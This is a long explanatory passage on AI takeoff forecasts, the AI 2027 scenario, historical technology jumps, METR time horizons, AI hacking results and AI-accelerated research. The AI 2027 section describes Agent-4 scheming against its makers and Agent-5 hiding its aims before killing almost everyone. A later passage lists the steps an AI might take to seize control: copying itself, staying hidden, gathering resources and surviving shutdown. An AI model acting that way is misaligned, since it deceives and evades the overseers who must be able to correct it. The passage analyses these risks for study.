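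In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group, put the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%. The model gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both figures because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design and manufacture. In the median simulation, better research taste is not enough to sustain an explosion by itself, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they shorten at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

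Lifland's estimates allow for very different amounts of benefit before a catastrophe. If superintelligence arrives within a year of automated coding and takes control at once, people will have had at most a year of superb software, and most drugs that AI designed in that time will still be in trials. If the interval lasts more than three years, which Lifland considers 40% likely, some of those drugs could be in use. The estimates do not include any time that a misaligned superintelligence might spend preparing to take control.

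Much of the range comes from a single guess about how fast research taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland looked at the same evidence, but Kokotajlo scores this speed at 3.0, while Lifland's score in April 2026 was 2.1. Lifland told a reader that using his own number in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also began to count the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can use its latest discoveries, which lowered the project's estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff.

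Kwa built his own model because he found theirs too complicated. His has 8 parameters to their 33, and he made several of its assumptions deliberately cautious. In the model, AI never fully automates AI research, and the work people still do limits the speed-up to tenfold if AI does 90% of the tasks and a hundredfold if it does 99%. The median date for AI being able to do 99% of AI research is 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher in most simulations, even though AI never becomes better than people at choosing experiments.

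This result is good evidence that a forecast of very powerful AI in the 2030s does not depend on the more speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. It is not evidence of a sudden takeoff, because Kwa did not model what happens after AI takes over the research. Both models also assume that computing power will keep growing for some years and that better software will keep leading to more automation. If either assumption is wrong, the agreement between the models is little evidence for the forecast.

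Kwa also found that the AI Futures Model's date for the automated coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one assumption, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings and the next will take four months. If all ten take equally long, the total is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64. METR has measured too few doublings to say which is right, and Kwa doubts that the time horizon has a clear enough meaning at very long tasks for anyone to find out.

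The assumption can also hide disagreements. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder must reliably complete tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland says 125 years. The difference is about seven doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at Lifland's estimate of the current pace. In the model, the difference delays the automated coder by only fourteen months because the later doublings are so quick.

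Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that programmers with AI worked twice as fast as they would without it, and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. He thought full automation would mean working twenty times as fast. The extra speed would then have to rise from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the numbers for each and admit that they may have leaned towards answers they already believed.

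The forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. The December 2025 model predicted automated coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, mostly because of corrections to the method. The earlier model had assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the rate of progress, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In April 2026, after several coding systems performed better than expected, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030.

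In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, saw a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. Their forecasts changed mainly because METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and had guessed that AI itself caused most of the increase.

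A forecast that can move by a year or more after one new estimate is a poor basis for planning around a particular date. The models are more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Someone who expects a long interval should be able to say whether they expect AI to be slow to acquire research taste, chips to be scarce, or ideas to run out quickly, all of which can be partly measured.

### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

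A model of AI research gives dates for when AI would gain certain abilities, but doesn't describe what people would be doing in the meantime. *AI 2027* describes this for one very fast takeoff.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming in March 2027 and keeps the system to itself. In July it releases a cheaper version that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. The public gets many new apps and video games made in a month. One American in ten considers an AI "a close friend", and companies almost stop hiring programmers.

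By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, so it cares about succeeding and treats its makers' rules as an annoyance. Safety researchers find signs that it is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A Chinese company is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The story's two endings diverge at this vote.

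In the "race" ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. By December, Agent-5 is advising senior politicians and generals, who find it so useful that losing it would feel like losing a best friend. The economy is booming by then, but people have passed the point of no return without noticing.

In the scenario, the largest benefits come after Agent-5 reaches the public in mid-2028. Many people lose their jobs, but the government is rich enough to pay them generously, and new medicines arrive every week. By the end of the year factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate an end to the arms race, on terms that serve the two AIs at humanity's expense. Most people now live in luxury without working, and by late 2029 most diseases have cures and nobody is poor. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost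 everyone within hours.

In the scenario, people therefore have very capable AI for about three years, large gains in income for about two, and cures for most diseases for less than one. Only the first five months, which bring better software and entertainment, come before the point of no return. The medical timeline may also be too optimistic, because cures for most diseases arrive within about eighteen months of Agent-5's release, and many drug trials take longer than that.

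Agent-5 could perhaps seize power in December 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it provides these benefits to earn their trust. In this story, a misaligned AI that is cautious and good at politics produces more benefits before the catastrophe than a reckless one would.

The scenario's details are unlikely to be right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says that anything so specific will be unlikely. Even ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being true. This is a weak objection to the story's main idea, because a different goal could lead to the same result. But readers need to work out which details matter. The committee's vote and how long Agent-5 waits matter far more than the number of robots.

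Scenarios can also be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. AI 2027 was right that AI would begin to automate programming in early 2026, and apparently wrong that China would by now have merged its leading AI projects. This record gives some reason to trust the group on how quickly AI improves, but almost no reason to trust them on whether AI will conceal its aims or how patiently it would wait, since those parts of the story begin in 2027. The story shows that great benefits and sudden extinction could both happen without any obviously impossible step, but not how likely this is.

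### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Agent-5 waits more than two years to attack, but Yudkowsky expects things to go much faster. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a computational scientist at Pfizer, tries to identify what a fast catastrophe (within minutes to a couple of weeks) would require, and breaks it into six conditions.

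1. Someone builds a superintelligent AI.
2. The AI either already has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or still has to acquire it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns this knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
5. The knowledge and control together are enough to cause one.
6. The AI, or someone directing it, quickly uses this power to do harm.

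Like Pinker, Luuk thinks the need for experiments would hold an AI back, so the third condition usually fails when the AI has to invent something physical. He thinks the AI would have an easier route if a dangerous system already existed, protected only by a password or a few people's permission, because it would have nothing to invent. It would also be easier if everything the AI needed were digital, because it could then learn quickly.

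To estimate how much intelligence helps, Luuk simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one idea at a time. An ordinary agent picks the best available idea 10% of the time and a superintelligent agent does so 90% of the time; otherwise, they pick at random. If one idea in ten is useful, the ordinary agent succeeds on 19% of its tests and the superintelligent agent on 91%, which makes the superintelligent agent 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, its advantage approaches but never exceeds nine times. When each test took a hundred times longer, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of about 9.

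Luuk's figure of nine is simply 90% divided by 10%, so it is not a discovery about superintelligence. The superintelligent agent's advantage rose as high as 82 times when he compared it with an agent that chose almost entirely at random. His agents also cannot run more tests at once or design one experiment that answers several questions, which are two of the main ways a cleverer scientist saves time. The simulation does illustrate how slow approvals can reduce a superintelligent agent's advantage. When some actions needed lengthy approval, its advantage in the digital setting fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, because an agent that wastes no time on bad ideas spends most of its time waiting for permission.

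The chain helps identify which link someone doubts. Multiplying the conditions' probabilities as if they were independent would be a mistake. Five links with a 70% chance each would give 17%, which is too low because an AI able to learn what it needs within two weeks is also more likely to gain control within two weeks. The conditions also describe only a fast catastrophe. If learning or gaining control takes years, the AI can still cause a catastrophe afterwards, as Agent-5 does. Luuk's objection is therefore mainly an argument that people would have more time, both to enjoy what AI produces and to notice that something is wrong.

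### Losing influence without an attack

People might also lose control without any AI turning on them. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand one role after another to AI because it does the work better. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their account. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the managers who make decisions. In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective state in which citizens no longer have a real say. Eventually institutions stop serving human interests and nobody can reverse the change.

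Decisions to use AI produce both the benefits and the loss of influence. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger while the share of income that goes to wages falls from 60% to 12%. Total wages would still double, so most workers could feel better off every year. But employers and governments would depend on them much less. A strike would do little damage, and a government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Anyone who refused to use AI would fall behind competitors who used it.

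In this account, the years of benefit could last for decades and have no clear end. People living through them might have generous payments, good medicine and little work, much like the characters in *AI 2027* in 2029. Unlike in that scenario, there would be no secret plan to discover. Every AI might do exactly what its owner asked, in which case tests for misalignment would find nothing wrong. Whether the result is a catastrophe depends partly on what the institutions do afterwards. A population without power could stay comfortable for a long time, or could starve when supporting it became inconvenient.

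Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, also from 2025, is gradual but less pleasant. She expects manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption to add up until society is too weak to survive a further shock. The harms would be visible for years, so people would get many more warnings than in Kulveit's account.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a critique of both accounts in August 2026. He objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies also contain people who notice a loss, organise and fight back. He finds it implausible that humanity would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

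This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the natural result of present trends, but a less persuasive reason to expect that people would stop it. Opposition is strongest when people are suffering, and in Kulveit's account most people could be getting richer. They would also have to act before they lost the power to strike, vote or refuse. In *AI 2027*, protests, a leaked memo and foreign governments' demands for a pause are not enough, although one changed vote on the committee would have produced a tie.

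Jedlička also argues that the first great disruption may come from what people expect AI to do. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, even if its finances are sound. Similarly, people who believed that superintelligence was a year away might abandon careers, riot or ban the technology, and a government might attack a rival's data centres to avoid losing the race. In *AI 2027*, American officials ask for plans for such an attack in August 2027, before anyone has built a superintelligence. A war that began this way could be a sudden catastrophe before most of the benefits arrived, even if the AI was neither misaligned nor especially powerful.

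## Measured jumps in past technologies and in AI

Comparisons with apes and nuclear reactors show that sudden jumps are possible, but not how often they happen in technology. Historical records give some idea of how often, provided there is a way to compare jumps in different measures, such as the size of ships and the speed of messages.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures how many years early a new record comes, compared with the past rate of progress. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. Someone now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the new record is 95 years early. AI Impacts counts a record more than ten years early as a jump, and one more than a hundred years early as a large jump.

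The size of a jump depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years early if ships would otherwise have grown at a constant percentage rate. But British warships had been growing at a rising percentage rate, and if all ships followed that pattern, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Likewise, AI progress that looks like a jump to someone who expects a constant rate will look smooth to someone who expects it to speed up.

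### Ten large jumps in old technologies

AI Impacts built a non-random sample of technologies by listing inventions that sounded sudden, searching online for more, and offering a bounty for suggestions. The sample contained 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen had one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps came from patchy records, in which a point a century off the curve is not very surprising, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and clear.

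The first transatlantic telegraph cable was one such jump. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a short message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The cable was about 2,085 years ahead of the trend in message speed. But it was so slow that a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. It stopped working after about a month, and its replacement came eight years later.

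Nuclear weapons were another jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the force of TNT per kilogram to about twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the force of TNT per kilogram, which put them about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. They were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so a graph of force per dollar might show no jump. But force per kilogram mattered more at Hiroshima, because it allowed a single aircraft to destroy the city.

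About a third of the trends had a large, clear jump. That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, and AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The figures are also hard to apply to AI. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in the old trends were large, clear jumps. The main index of AI capability had thirteen record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026, so the same rate would give about a one-in-six chance that at least one of them was a century ahead of the previous trend. That estimate is not credible, because old technologies often went decades between records, whereas AI companies set a new one every month or two.

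*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that single features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend for American deaths from syphilis. An earlier drug seems to have worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump of ten years either. If AI follows this pattern, people's health and incomes will improve more smoothly than any single ability of an AI system, but a catastrophe might depend on just one such ability.

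Grace also noticed that jumps often come at the start of a period of faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect progress to stay fast afterward rather than return to the old pace.

### General measures of AI

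The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing to a single trend for AI. The research group Epoch AI calculates it by combining scores from many tests. Its scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Epoch reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point step is a little over four months of progress. The trend line that Epoch fitted to earlier record holders reaches 168 in mid-November, so Fable 5.2 was six points above the trend, or about five months early. Its score was near the top of Epoch's 90%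 prediction range for a new record at that date, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1.

This is tiny by the standards of the historical survey. A ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts counts, would take 140 points, which is more than the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the index. But much smaller jumps could matter for safety. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the automation of programming and the point of no return, and because AI is speeding up research, those months contain at least two years of progress at the earlier rate. A two-year jump, which would be much larger than any on the index so far, could therefore skip the whole period in which the characters have a chance to notice the danger.

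A clearer break came in late 2024 with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scored about eight points above the trend for earlier models. That trend had risen six points a year, so the jump equaled well over a year of progress. The best scores then rose 14 points a year, as Grace's observation would suggest. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for this acceleration in the index and three other measures, and some of those three showed a similar break.

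Small differences on the index mean little, because Epoch's 90% range for a typical leading model extends about three points either side of its score, and scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch recalculates the index. Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius, so whether a new model is "a big leap" depends on the scale. Measuring jumps in years avoids part of this problem, because it only requires estimating when the old trend would have reached the new score. That date still depends on how one extends the trend, as it did for the *Great Eastern*.

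### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in hours of human work instead of on an arbitrary scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to show how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The tasks are mostly in software. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days), a tenfold increase each year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave longer doubling times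 of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and saw no very large jumps.

Some of this acceleration may come from changes in the tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the AI models were the same. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Still, the doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to over four months of progress.

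It is hard to recognise a jump when it happens. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would pass 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At 131 days per doubling, going from five hours to 12 should take about five and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was three months ahead of the trend. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would put the model anywhere from two months behind the trend to more than a year ahead.

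Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than the other tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours. An AI that improved steadily would appear to jump on METR's chart as it went from 3 minutes to 30.

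The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software, partly because AI was bad at seeing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. If all horizons double every four months or so, work with a horizon 100 times shorter lags by a little over two years. AI could therefore be very good at programming for some time before it helps much with physical or visual work.

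One recent result might be a jump of several years. Researchers had measured how long a task AI could do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this length would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at 15 to 40 minutes already, perhaps three years early. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and the true figure could be as low as 8 minutes, but even that would be more than a year ahead of the prediction. The ability does little for users directly, since they can let the AI write its reasoning down. It matters more to safety, because the people who monitor AI systems rely heavily on reading that reasoning.

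### Hacking, and tasks with many steps

AI's hacking ability has improved more abruptly than general measures of its capability. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of how well it could hack. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

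In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Conditions favoured the models, since they ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research.

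GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 on Epoch's index and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, a difference of about seven months of progress. On the institute's network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This second jump can't be converted into years of progress, because a score that had always been zero has no trend to extend.

Steady improvement can produce this kind of result. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the AI has the same independent chance of success at each. An AI that succeeds at 90% of steps completes 12% of attacks (0.9^20), and one that succeeds at 99% of steps completes 82%. If the failure rate per step starts at 20% and halves every four months, the share of attacks completed rises over sixteen months from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and then 78%. With 100 steps, going from 90% to 99% per step raises success from about one attempt in 38,000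 to more than one in three.

Real attacks are more complicated, partly because failures are often not a matter of luck. On METR's tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI may also be able to retry a step or find a way round it. And if it is good at 19 of the steps but cannot do the remaining one, a single new skill takes it from 0% to nearly 100%, which is a real jump in ability. The network test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the original research suggests that new skills played some part.

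Aeroplanes made a similar jump in 1919. Grace describes how they had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but had not affected the record for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly that far without stopping. The first nonstop flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Anyone who had followed the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this. Similarly, the share of steps that earlier models completed might have given the institute some warning of its result, even while all of them failed the test.

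If a catastrophe requires every step to succeed, the danger could rise very quickly while AI improved at an ordinary pace. To take control from people, an AI might have to copy itself to other computers, stay hidden, get money and equipment, and survive attempts to shut it down. Most benefits don't require such reliability. An assistant that gets 90% of steps right does 18 out of 20, and a person can do the other two. AI could therefore be useful for years while it was still hopeless at taking over, then become good at it within a generation or two of models. (Benefits that depend on AI working alone, such as surgery by robots in places without surgeons, would also come late and suddenly.)

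Failed attempts could give people warning, since an AI with a 12% chance of success fails about seven times for every success. But an AI that waited until it was sure of winning, like the one in *AI 2027*, would give no such warning. People can also make individual steps harder. If a defence cuts the chance of success at one step from 99% to 20%, it cuts the chance of completing the attack from 82% to 17%.

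### AI research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A lasting increase in the speed of progress would matter more than any single jump, and by the formula for self-acceleration it could lead to further increases. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. A securities filing followed in October, and Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

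Neither figure measures progress. More code may mean longer programs, or experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Even if 45 times as much code were worth 45 times as many researchers, those researchers would still share the same chips. With the range of values that Thomas Kwa uses for the effect of labour, research would then be only about 1.5 to 4 times as productive.

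The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

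When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to tests than competitors' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

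Anthropic's own view was close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had made its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. A fuller, confidential version of that statement gave a best estimate of just under two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of automated research.

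The acceleration is harder to see in scores for public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that these scores alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no lasting change in speed, but says that scores for internal models rule this out. Public scores have since become more suggestive of acceleration. Epoch's best score rose by about 14 points in the thirteen months to October 2025 and by about 24 in the next thirteen, 1.7 times as fast. This comparison overstates the recent speed, because the later period starts with a model about two points below the trend and ends with one six points above it. If the true rate had doubled to 28 points a year, the best score after six months would be only seven points higher than expected, so one unusually good or bad model could falsely suggest the change or hide it.

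In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

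The two statements from Google DeepMind can both be true. New ideas get harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI, and a steady rate could include a large contribution from it. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains more recent than the October figures covered. The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind could also be real, for example because of how much of their computing power they let AI use for experiments. The published totals for code don't show how much AI contributed. To find out, a company would have to compare similar projects with and without AI, or at least estimate how fast it would have moved without it.

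Outsiders cannot check much of the existing evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic also had a stock market flotation that autumn, and investors like to hear that a company's product is speeding up its research. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. Choosing what to work on is not such a task, and it may be the most important part of AI research as well as the least measured. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models in its November update to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical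 arguments. These are early, small tests of research taste, which forecasts of superintelligence depend on heavily, and there is not yet a trend to show how quickly AI is acquiring it.

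## Benefits predicted and benefits measured so far

The largest benefits that anyone at a leading AI company predicts are in medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guessed that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine could advance as much as they would in 50 to 100 years with human scientists alone. That might include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan.

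### Why biology might go ten times faster

Amodei thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed the DNA sequences behind it in bacteria in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool. Amodei concludes that the delay came from a lack of insight. He also notes that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, he adds, so millions of AI scientists could pursue them at once.

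This is plausible, but hindsight makes missed connections look easier to spot than they were. The same few people might also make many discoveries because they have the best laboratories and first choice of students.

Amodei accepts that cells and animals take time to grow, that good data are often missing, that some biological systems are too complicated to predict, and that people slow things down once clinical trials begin. He therefore predicts a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one, and is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

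He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and statistics partly supports this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a standard trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' outcomes vary. If a drug is ten times as effective, with a d of 1 rather than 0.1, each group needs 16 patients rather than 1,600.

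Safety testing is harder to speed up, because however effective a drug is, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand. Even a small trial can take a long time if the disease develops slowly. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines, Amodei's favourite precedent, in about nine months, but those vaccines had a large effect and were tested during an epidemic that infected enough volunteers to show it quickly.

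Even if trials stay slow, AI could greatly increase the number of new drugs. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. AI that made discovery ten times as fast would shorten the total only from 12 years to 8.4. But it could also send ten times as many drugs into trials each year, so patients would eventually get ten times as many new treatments. Amodei's forecast relies on this increase and on very good drugs getting through trials in about a year, which would shorten their total to 1.4 years. If a catastrophe came five years after powerful AI, patients would have had several years of new drugs with one-year trials, but none with eight-year trials.

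Some of the delay comes before any patient is involved. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, shares Amodei's hopes but argues that many of the obstacles in biology are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in almost every experiment in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Even in *E. coli*, the most closely studied microbe, nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work without trying it. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling its results.

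McCarty also suggests remedies, such as cheaper DNA and faster-growing microbes. A bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia doubles every 9.4 minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for *E. coli*. AI could help with most of these remedies, so his objection is mainly that laboratories have to produce faster and better measurements before AI can learn to simulate a cell. Simulation could then replace many of the experiments.

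### From celebrating benefits to asking for a slower pace

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers of the same powerful AI. He feared it might act on aims of its own, help people commit mass murder, help a government or company seize power, throw many people out of work, or change the world too fast for society to remain stable. He thought the odds of overcoming these dangers were good if people acted carefully, and he expected a far better world afterwards. At the time he wanted only limited regulation while people looked for evidence that would justify more.

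According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei predicted that AI would be as capable as any human within two years but would eliminate only half of entry-level office jobs within five, because firms would take time to adopt it. Kahn also checked Amodei's forecast from early 2025 that AI would write up to 90% of all code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses AI wrote 20% to 40% of the code. Amodei had been about right on what AI could do but too optimistic about how quickly others would use it, and that error also matters for his forecast about medicine.

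By June, Amodei was more worried about slow governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years that Congress can take to pass a law.

In September Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them, but now he thought that even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies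 in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

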